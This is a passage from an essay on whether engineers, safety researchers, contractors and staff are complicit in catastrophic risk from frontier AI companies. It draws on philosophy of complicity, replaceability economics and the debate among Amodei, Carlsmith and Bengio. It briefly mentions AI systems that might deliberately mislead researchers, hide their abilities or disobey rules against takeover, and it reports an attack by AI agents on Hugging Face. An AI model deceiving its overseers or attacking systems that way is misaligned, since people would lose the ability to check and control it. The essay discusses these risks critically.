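| Labeller never told what the data is for | Doubtful, because the labeller doesn't know the joint aim | Not to blame if the labeller could not have known |
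| Office cook | Accountable only if cooking counts as taking part in the project | Little or no blame, because the contribution is so small |

The pretraining engineer intends to help build the model and knows what it is. Nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, but Kutz requires only an intention to take part in the joint act that creates the danger. Lepora and Goodin would also find that the engineer contributes knowingly and centrally. An engineer who designs the training run may be a co-principal, like the driver who dumps the waste, which would make "complicit" too mild a word. An engineer who is easy to replace might argue for a lower score on contribution, but this would not change Kutz's verdict. Liguori's distinction is less helpful here because it works best when somebody intends the harm. The engineer could say that the danger is only a side effect, but could still lack a good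 enough reason to accept it.

The safety researcher is harder to judge. Suppose the unimproved model would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and the company has a 20% chance of releasing it. The researcher halves the risk, which reassures the company and raises the chance of release to 80%:

Without the research: 20% × 2% = 0.4%

With the research: 80% × 1% = 0.8%

The public is in more danger even though the model is safer. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same research would have cut the risk from 2% to 1%. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this difference could decide whether the researcher is to blame overall. On Kutz's account, the researcher takes part in the release in both cases, and "I only work on safety" sounds rather like Miriam's excuse.

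*Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection* considers a similar problem in farming. The philosopher Adam Shriver, a vegan who would like factory farming to end, has advocated editing farm animals' genes so that they suffer less. The article argues that supporting this work probably makes a person complicit in keeping factory farms going, though less so than a scientist who wants the farms to prosper. Similarly, an AI safety researcher with Shriver's motives would deserve less blame than a colleague who mainly wants to beat a competitor to market. But a researcher who wants the company to build a more dangerous model to study it intends that model as a means, as Christine intended her arrangement with the escort service.

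Whether the labeller is complicit depends on what they know. Kutz treats ignorant participation as a further problem, since it is hard to intend to do one's part in a project one doesn't know about. Lepora and Goodin answer more clearly that a labeller with no way of finding out what the data is for bears no blame, even if the data turns out to be essential. Stanbury and colleagues call this non-wilful ignorance. A chemist who kept receiving questions about making nerve agents more stable and avoided asking why would be wilfully ignorant.

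How much the labeller must investigate depends on what they could realistically discover. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that when only one side understands a system, that side is responsible for being honest about it. Dent was writing about agencies that buy AI software, but the point applies equally to contractors who help make it. An intermediary that knows the purpose and conceals it may be much more to blame than the labeller, as Sam is more to blame than Jim.

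A cook at an AI company knows who eats the food and serves it voluntarily, so ignorance is no excuse. But serving lunch is far removed from training a model, and the engineers could eat elsewhere. Lepora and Goodin would therefore assign the cook little blame, if any. Kutz's answer would depend on how the cook understands the job. A cook who means only to feed people may not be taking part in the project at all, while one who believes in the company's mission and hopes good lunches will speed up the next model seems to have a participatory intention. Since both cooks serve the same lunches, it would be strange if enthusiasm alone made the second answerable for a risk to everyone on Earth.

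## "If I do not, someone else will"

An engineer may accept that a company's next model will endanger the public and still see no point in quitting, because the company would soon fill the job. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. The argument goes like this:

1. If I refuse the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do the work about as well and as carefully as I would.
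3. So the model will be equally dangerous whether or not I take the job.
4. The danger is a reason to refuse only if refusing would reduce it.
5. So the danger gives me no reason to refuse.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on two predictions about hiring and one moral principle. Kutz rejects the principle, since he holds bomber crews accountable for a raid that no single crew could have stopped.

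### George the chemist

Weapons scientists used this argument long before AI engineers did. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003) opens with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that his country would do better to stop the research, but says that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will.

Bernard Williams described a harder case two years earlier, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find a job, and his wife's work to support the family strains their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who would push the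 research along faster. George would support his family and slow the research by accepting.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would think George should obviously accept. Williams thinks accepting would be wrong. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George would have to set aside his opposition to these weapons because another chemist is keen on them. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions. Williams's objection doesn't depend on George feeling guilty, since a utilitarian could weigh that guilt against his family's needs and conclude that he should get over it.

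Integrity gives a reason to refuse only to people who have such convictions, and Williams doesn't think that reason is always decisive. In his other case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a traveller shoots one. Williams thinks the traveller should probably shoot. An engineer who could make extinction less likely by taking a reckless rival's place seems closer to the traveller than to George, because so many lives are at stake. But the traveller knows what will happen if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept. The engineer can only guess how the rival would behave, and the public has not asked for the engineer's help.

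### Contributions too small to notice

On a team of hundreds, an engineer might offer another excuse, that one person's work would be too small to matter even if nobody filled the vacancy. Glover replies with a story about bandits, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but all the villagers go hungry again.

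Glover concludes that each bandit's share of the harm is a fraction of the whole, not zero. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019) explain that each bandit has still taken 100 beans, or one lunch. One student objected that many real shares are tiny. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, for example, but such a small share of the harm may not make driving wrong.

The New Statesman (2025) describes a more disturbing version devised by Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns up a thousand machines by one imperceptible step. A thousand victims end up in severe pain, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

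The philosopher Julia Nefsky asks why someone who makes no difference should count as part of that set. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she also doubts that Kutz's account solves the problem. Suppose one of two friends at a picnic spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches drinks. On Kutz's view, the second friend may owe the gardener an apology but did nothing wrong. Nefsky considers the reply that the torturers, unlike the picnickers, can expect their joint project to cause harm. She thinks people will disagree about whether that is enough if dropping out would help nobody.

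Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that such acts make no difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should expect to cause, on average, the suffering of one chicken:

1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

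The same reasoning applies to staff. If a company can run one more dangerous project for every 25 engineers it employs, a resignation has a 1 in 25 chance of stopping one. Dividing the harm equally among the engineers gives the same result, but Kagan rejects that method. If five people rescue 25 others when four rescuers would have been enough, dividing the credit equally gives each rescuer five lives. That would wrongly justify the fifth rescuer, who wasn't needed, in joining the group instead of saving a stranger whom no one else could save.

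Kagan's argument is harder to apply to the torturers, because it isn't clear that any single step triggers more pain. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) says that Kagan holds that every such case has a threshold, and that Nefsky exposed serious flaws in his argument without showing that his conclusion is false. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending Kagan's side, argues that either many acts each make a tiny difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

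Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that some acts have no chance of making a difference and others have only a negligible chance. For the second point she cites Mark Budolfson, who criticises Kagan's approach in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018). For instance, an AI company with spare engineers might keep running the same projects after almost any single resignation.

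Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help without making a difference. Someone who votes in a national election helps to elect their candidate, though the result would almost certainly be the same without them. She thinks we therefore have a duty to help often enough, not on every occasion. An engineer could meet this duty by turning down enough dangerous tasks over the years, but the duty gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to accept one job.

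Kagan's argument seems stronger for AI than for the torturers, because a company either trains a model or doesn't. But it addresses only the objection that one person's contribution is small. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, the number of engineers never falls, so no resignation can stop a project.

### Harmful jobs and good causes

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) measures the difference a worker makes by comparing her with the person who would otherwise have had the job. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of only one life a week. The paper applies the same comparison to harmful work. Suppose Sophie takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If someone else would have produced just as much carbon dioxide in her place,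 she makes nobody worse off, and the people her donations reach are better off.

A financial trader is in a different position, because a replacement would trade different commodities and so harm different people. MacAskill thinks the trader's donations would then have to do much more good than the trading does harm, unless the trader can cause less harm than the replacement. An AI engineer is more like Sophie in this respect, since extinction would kill the same people whoever had the job.

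MacAskill compares how much good different careers do and doesn't say which ones people are obliged to choose. He also doesn't defend working as a hit man or a concentration-camp guard, even to earn money for charity. On integrity, he argues that people sometimes serve their convictions best by doing work that seems to violate them. To support Karl Marx, for example, Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he hated.

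His other example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. The comparison is less helpful to an ambitious AI engineer than it might appear, because Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, while most engineers try to do their jobs well.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) for having sometimes promoted a misleadingly simple version of replaceability, partly in defence of potentially harmful jobs. Replaceability shows only that someone's real effect is smaller than it looks, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. The article adds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

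### What happens when one worker leaves

Labour economists can estimate how often someone else would take the job by measuring how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. The elasticity of labour supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of labour demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers reduce the number of workers they want when pay rises by 1%.

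When one worker withdraws, employers are one person short at the old rate of pay, so they offer slightly more. The higher pay attracts some new workers and persuades employers to do without some of the old jobs. Pay keeps rising until these two responses add up to one person. They happen in the ratio *s* to *d*, so new workers fill *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the gap, and the rest is lost:

Fall in employment = *d* / (*s* + *d*)

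Take illustrative values of 1.5 for *s* and 0.5 for *d*:

0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.25

In a market of 10,000 workers, pay would rise by 0.005%. That would attract three-quarters of a worker and eliminate a quarter of a job. Employers don't hire fractions of people, and most would not react to such a small change. But if 1,000 departures would eliminate 250 jobs, each departure eliminates a quarter of a job on average, just as each purchase in Kagan's example affects one chicken on average.

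The answer changes a great deal with the two elasticities, as these hypothetical values show.

| Situation | *s* | *d* | Fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many others are ready to do the work | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Workers and employers respond equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hardly anyone else can do the work | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Employers fill a fixed number of posts | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses this supply-and-demand model and warns that research reveals little about the values for particular industries. These values vary between industries. MiSoC, a research centre at the University of Essex, found from German data that employment in healthcare and education responds especially weakly to pay. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested in a comment on *Replaceability arguments are overblown* (Kuhn) that one extra worker in an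 ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. By the same logic, a worker who leaves would remove a similar amount.

Kuhn argues that the model understates the effect at firms that hire everyone who meets a high standard. If one recruit says no, such a firm has one fewer employee, because it was already hiring everyone else who qualified. Another commenter replied that the standard depends on how many good people are available, and that if enough people leave the field, firms will lower it and hire somebody they would have rejected before.

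An AI company that will pay almost anything has a low *d*, so it responds to a vacancy by raising its offer rather than giving up the post, but whether that works depends on how many other people can do the job. There may be hardly any in the next few months, but over several years high pay can lead students and physicists to retrain, which raises *s*. Refusing may therefore delay a project more than it shrinks the field.

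The elasticities also have to describe the right market. If an engineer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI is one person short but the supply of frontier AI engineers hasn't changed. The formula applies to the whole field only when someone leaves it altogether.

### How the substitute would behave

A headcount treats every worker alike, but a substitute may be less skilled or less careful. Suppose an engineer's work would add 10 units of danger, and there is a 75% chance that someone else would fill the post. If a less skilled substitute would add 9 units:

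Danger if the engineer accepts: 10

Expected danger if the engineer refuses: 75% × 9 = 6.75

By accepting, the engineer adds 3.25 units of expected danger, about a third of what they seem to add. If the substitute were reckless and would add 15 units, the expected danger after a refusal would be 11.25, and the engineer would make the public safer by accepting. Since the post might stay empty, the engineer can conclude this only if they believe the substitute would add more than about 13.3 units, a third more than they would add themselves.

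An older colleague told George about the chemist who would take the job if he refused, but most applicants don't know who would be hired in their place, and each can imagine being the careful one. The claim that a cautious company should lead the field applies the same reasoning to companies, and it too depends on how a company compares itself with its rivals.

The substitute who takes the job would otherwise have been doing something else. If a vacancy at a frontier company draws someone out of independent safety research, that research suffers, which is a reason not to create the vacancy. If it draws someone from a rival frontier company, the rival then has a vacancy. This continues until someone joins from outside the field or an employer leaves a post empty.

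For a safety researcher whose work actually reduces the danger, being replaceable is a reason against joining. If the company would otherwise hire someone almost as good, the researcher does less good by joining than it seems, and might do more in a job that nobody else would take.

### What very high pay reveals

An employer who could get equally good work from the next candidate for $1 million would have no reason to offer $100 million. A researcher who accepts $100 million therefore can't easily claim that anyone could do the job, since the employer apparently thinks the substitutes are worse.

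But a small difference in ability can justify a huge difference in pay. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on computation, and one researcher could save 1% more of it than the next-best candidate. Hiring the better researcher would save the company an extra $100 million, even though the two are almost interchangeable.

This doesn't make the researcher's effect on the danger trivial. If the project raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and hiring this researcher instead of the substitute accounts for a hundredth of that increase, the expected cost is:

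1% × 1% × 8 billion people = 800,000 deaths

Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to efficiency, so the real figure could be much lower or higher. But with so many lives at stake, a researcher may still make an enormous difference even if the company could hire someone almost as good.

The company might also be paying to keep the researcher away from a competitor. Suppose it thinks a researcher is worth $20 million more than the substitute, but expects to lose another $40 million if a rival hires them. It would pay up to $60 million extra, only a third of which reflects what the researcher would add to its own work. A researcher who chooses between two such companies may mostly affect which one is ahead, while refusing both would keep the researcher's skills from either. If a company hired the researcher only to deprive its rival and gave them little to do, accepting could even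 slow the field.

A company may also make a high offer because the researcher knows which methods have worked elsewhere, or because colleagues might follow if the researcher moves. Or the company may have made a mistake. When several bidders are unsure what someone is worth, the winner is often the one who overestimated the most.

Wealth from equity is much weaker evidence that someone was hard to replace, because Anthropic's growth multiplied the value of an administrator's options as much as those of an engineer hired on the same day. Better evidence is what the company offered the person at the time, and how far that exceeded its offers to others for the same role.

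Pay can't show what the company would do if a candidate refused the job. 80,000 Hours recommends asking the employer directly. A recruiter has a reason to flatter the candidate, but if a hiring manager says the project will wait until the right person turns up, that is fairly strong evidence against "someone else will". A candidate who is that hard to replace would also have some power to bargain over safety.

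### Contractors who are easy to replace

The replaceability argument is strongest for a contractor who labels ordinary data. If *s* is 10 and *d* is 0.5, one contractor's departure reduces employment by about a twentieth of a worker. If the intermediary pays a fixed rate and has a waiting list, it can pass the task to the next person without raising pay, and the departure has no effect on employment.

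Losing the job may still hurt the contractor badly. In *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, Rose and Shem-Tov studied full-time workers earning $15 an hour or less who lost their jobs when their firms shrank. Six years later, their earnings were 13% lower as a result, and they had lost more than $40,000 in total. These were not AI contractors, some of whom earn far more, but the finding shows that workers who are easy to replace can still struggle to find a comparable job. It is unreasonable to demand refusal on the grounds of consequences alone when it would achieve almost nothing and the person refusing might lose their home.

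Specialists can't rely on this excuse as easily. A suspicious chemist keeps receiving questions about stabilising nerve agents that perhaps only a few dozen people could write, and some of them would refuse too. Low pay doesn't prove that the chemist is easy to replace, because the company may have underpaid a rare expert who didn't know what the expertise was worth. A contractor with George's convictions would have a reason to turn down such work even if many others were waiting to do it.

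### When the substitute is an AI system

The July letter's signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research. If that happens, the "someone else" who does an engineer's work may be an AI system.

The employment formula could then be badly misleading, because the danger depends on how much research gets done, whether people or AI agents do it. If agents can do the work almost as cheaply as people, employers will stop hiring people as soon as pay rises a little, so *d* will be high. With *d* at 13.5 and *s* still at 1.5, one engineer's departure would reduce human employment by 0.9 of a worker. The engineer would seem almost irreplaceable, but if agents did all the missing work, the research would carry on as before.

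Replacing a worker with AI agents takes scarce chips that the company could use for something else. The company may also still need people to choose which experiments to run, check the results or approve a release. Someone in one of those jobs could become harder to replace as the rest of the work is automated, because much more research would depend on their decision. An engineer whose tasks agents can already do would be easier to replace, and would have had more effect by refusing earlier.

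The excuse is especially weak for engineers who build the automated researchers. If an agent can take over their work next year because they spent this year training it, they helped to make themselves replaceable. They could still argue that another engineer would have trained the agent, but that is again a prediction about people, and it may be false if few others have the skill.

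## The arguments for taking part, and the replies

Someone can defend joining a frontier AI company without arguing that another person would otherwise do the job. They may think that taking part does more good than harm, for one or more of four reasons: AI's benefits are worth the risk, careful developers should lead the field, safety researchers need access to the strongest models, or the pay can fund good causes.

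### The benefits are worth the risk

Dario Amodei's reasons for building AI are partly personal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth.

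Amodei also denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI could cure most major diseases, reduce poverty and speed up science.
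2. Developers who make the right choices can make the risk of catastrophe very small.
3. Benefits that large outweigh a very small risk.
4. It is right to help build a technology whose benefits outweigh its risks.
5. So it is right to help build powerful AI carefully.

Critics mostly attack the second premise. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic could succeed if the problem mainly requires competent operations and people who care about safety. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whoever builds AI.

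Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, thinks the problem is much harder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he sums up the best plan he knows for controlling superintelligence as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Developers would be lucky if they turned out not to need big scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to use weaker AI systems to make those advances very quickly. Those systems might make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. Researchers would find the systems' work increasingly hard to check, and they couldn't learn from a failure that killed everyone.

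The third premise leaves out the option of building powerful AI later. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI could prevent every one of those deaths, the expected loss from waiting a year would equal the loss from a 0.75% chance that all 8 billion people die:

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

On this crude count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a third of deaths, the threshold would be 0.25 points. The count leaves out AI's other benefits, which would raise the threshold, and the loss of future generations, which would lower it.

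Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 0.1% should oppose the delay, because waiting could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. But someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of 10% should support the delay if a year of safety research would remove even a tenth of that risk.

Amodei himself now wants a slower pace, though he still rejects a full stop. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

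Carlsmith doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everybody. In his view, the only viable justification for building superintelligence now is that someone else might build it anyway.

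### Careful developers should lead

Amodei founded Anthropic on a version of that justification:

1. If our company stopped, others would still build powerful AI.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. We are more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.
4. A careful company has the most influence on the others when it is at or near the front.
5. So helping our company stay there makes catastrophe less likely.

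Amodei calls the influence in the fourth premise a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He stresses that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

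*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, substantially updated August 2024) gives the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules created in 2023 that link the company's safeguards to the dangers of its models. The policy apparently influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar frameworks within the following year.

A careful company can still increase the danger by making the race faster. Suppose a rival working alone would run a 10% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company joins the race, has a 60% chance of finishing first, and would run a risk of only 6%:

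60% × 6% + 40% × 10% = 7.6%

So far, joining has made everyone safer. But if the extra competition leads both companies to hurry, and hurrying adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins:

60% × 9% + 40% × 13% = 10.6%

The careful company is still safer than its rival, but the world would have been slightly safer without it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could admire Anthropic's precautions and still wish it didn't exist. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it remains committed to making AI companies compete on safety.

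Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but thinks its record supports the strategy. Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since the AI industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without the company. He cautions that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's talented staff would be doing instead.

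People who believe they are careful can also use that belief to justify being less careful. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned in about August 2026, partly because it was no longer clear that the world was better off with the company in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people who trust Anthropic more than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find it easier to justify compromises on safety. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

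People outside Anthropic can check some of this against the company's decisions. After the critic Nathan Calvin asked what Anthropic really was, Amodei answered in October 2026 with a list of costly choices. Mowshowitz compares Amodei's list with Calvin's.

| Evidence that Anthropic puts safety first | Evidence that it puts racing first |
|---|---|
| It delayed its Mythos model | It made deals for $500 billion of computing power |
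| It refused to sell to companies based in China | Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks |
| It filters biological requests very aggressively | It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show the risk was acceptable |
| It supported SB 53, a state AI safety law | It drafted a federal bill that would override parts of state law |

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making the choices on Amodei's list, though he thinks other considerations compelled several of them. The most serious item on Calvin's list is that Anthropic abandoned its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. That promise was the clearest way for the company to show that it would put safety before its lead. If rivals copied the original policy, they may copy the weaker one too.

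The delay in training Anthropic's next model is harder to assess. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical engineer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is safe to go ahead. That objection will weaken if Anthropic keeps its promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei says some of these evaluators have already started work.

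The argument for leading also needs a stopping point, or it would justify continuing at any level of danger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself in an interview, said he would want to stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask whether stopping might persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they might dismiss it and carry on.

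Karnofsky's answer is reasonable, but it means that in the unclear cases, whether a company stops depends on its rivals as well as on the danger. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes Anthropic's real plan is to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use its lead to do safety research. CA23 agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research.

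Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, rejects the race argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which he addressed on 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He accepts that chief executives face real pressure from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in. Americans argue that China must not automate AI research first, and each American company claims that only it would use the technology morally. Bengio replies that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate it adequately in time, even though the companies are asking for regulation.

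Bengio compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. In the week before his letter, Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, and Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his. Altman had said, "We have a choice in front of us," but Bengio thinks the companies' chief executives don't act as if they believe they have a choice.

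Bengio is right that the companies can't all be the most responsible one. But the argument for leading requires only that Anthropic be better prepared than its rivals, which could be true even if Anthropic is unprepared. To refute the argument, he would have to show that Anthropic's participation makes the race more dangerous, or that refusing to take part would do more good.

Refusal might do more good by setting an example. If every company would be safer if they all stopped together, perhaps each should do what it wants all of them to do. Carlsmith answers that this works only with rivals who reason the same way, and some rivals say they will go ahead regardless. That answer is more convincing about a reckless newcomer than about OpenAI and Anthropic. Their chief executives told the Security Council almost the same thing, so each company has less excuse for assuming that the other could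 never agree to slow down.

### Safety researchers need access and influence

A safety researcher can doubt that any company should be racing and still want to work for one:

1. Some research that could prevent a catastrophe requires the strongest models and detailed knowledge of how companies train them.
2. Researchers get these mainly by working at a frontier company.
3. Safety staff can also influence what the company builds and releases.
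4. So a safety researcher can often do more to prevent a catastrophe from inside.

80,000 Hours accepts much of this. It says people inside AI companies can work with stronger models, more computing power, better information and more experienced collaborators. Some protective jobs hardly exist elsewhere, such as guarding against theft of a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

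Carlsmith's job is similar. He went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, which he could not have done as an outsider. He acknowledges the objection that most of the danger comes from models that will disobey any such document. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write, but building a model that follows it is hard. He still thought the work was worth trying, partly because he expected to learn how a company puts ideas about safety into practice.

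The second premise has become weaker since he joined. Amodei gives METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, as an example of evaluators who could receive the same kind of access as employees and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR in 2026. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. If enough companies admit outside evaluators, researchers like Benton may be able to study the strongest models without being paid by their developers. However, most research isn't evaluation, and an evaluator can't redesign a training run.

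Bengio mainly objects that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A good example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was developed partly to make models do what people want. 80,000 Hours says this technique has helped to control models but has arguably also sped up the whole field. The organization still guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk overall, though it admits that experts disagree about which research does.

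These claims are compatible, because a company may release a model sooner once researchers have made it safer. If the company would have released it anyway, Bengio's objection gives the researchers little reason to stop.

Bengio doesn't condemn staff who stay, and he concedes that they have real reasons to. The main one is that they have far more information and resources for doing good than the public does. But he asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards catastrophe.

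He says he once failed to do this himself. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would solve the problem in time. After ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer reconcile those beliefs with what he saw, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

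Bengio also quotes Jacob Coxon, who described people at Anthropic as having accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. He thinks this fatalism keeps them from seeing that each of them still has a choice. Bengio's history is a good reason for staff to check their reasoning, but it can't show that they are wrong. Someone who wants to leave can also reason badly, for example by ignoring the good their work does because quitting would feel cleaner.

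Bengio has an interest of his own, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He ends up recruiting for it, saying that it is short of time and of people like his readers. His interest matters most for his claim that LawZero is on a better path, which also has the least evidence so far. Critics doubt that LawZero's approach will work well enough in practice, or soon enough to matter. His interest matters less for his objection to company safety work, because staff can check that against what their own employer does.

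The third premise, about influence, has evidence on both sides. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Several senior members left in the spring of 2024, reportedly because the team hadn't received that computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Some months earlier, the board had dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he did, and the board was replaced. OpenAI's staff clearly had power when they acted together, but they used it to restore Altman.

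The July letter is a more encouraging example. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it after more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed. About six weeks later, Amodei used its language in his own plan and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators. He gives two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The letter may have influenced him, or he may have signed it because he already agreed.

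A single researcher has much less influence than 1,200 researchers. People who oppose all work at frontier companies argue that the most sensitive information goes to senior staff, that anyone who objects too often loses standing, and that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. Carlsmith also distrusts plans that rely on Anthropic doing good things at a crippling cost to its business.

He offers the useful starting assumption that a new employee will add to whatever the institution is already doing. If the company does harm overall, the employee should expect to do harm too, unless they have a specific reason to think their own work counteracts that harm. "I would have influence" is too vague, but protecting the weights from thieves or testing whether a model hides its abilities is specific enough to examine.

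### Giving the money away

Some people choose a well-paid job so that they can donate much of the income, which is known as earning to give. Applied to frontier AI, the argument is:

1. This job would pay me far more than I need.
2. I would give much of the money to causes that save lives or make AI safer.
3. The gifts would do much more good than my work does harm.
4. It is permissible to do some harm for the sake of a much greater good.
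5. So I may take the job.

The sums are large enough to take the argument seriously. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares. At the offer price, that comes to about $107–112 billion:

7 × (230 to 240 million shares) × $83 × 80% = $107–112 billion

Bengio says that Canada and Germany together have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. One per cent of the founders' pledge would be worth more than five times as much.

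Ordinary employees can multiply their gifts through the company's matching scheme. Suppose someone hired before May 2024 has $1 million in vested shares and pledges half, which Anthropic matches three to one:

$500,000 + 3 × $500,000 = $2,000,000

Charities receive twice the value of the original holding, and the employee keeps $500,000. Charities would receive at most $500,000 from the same holding under the terms for later hires.

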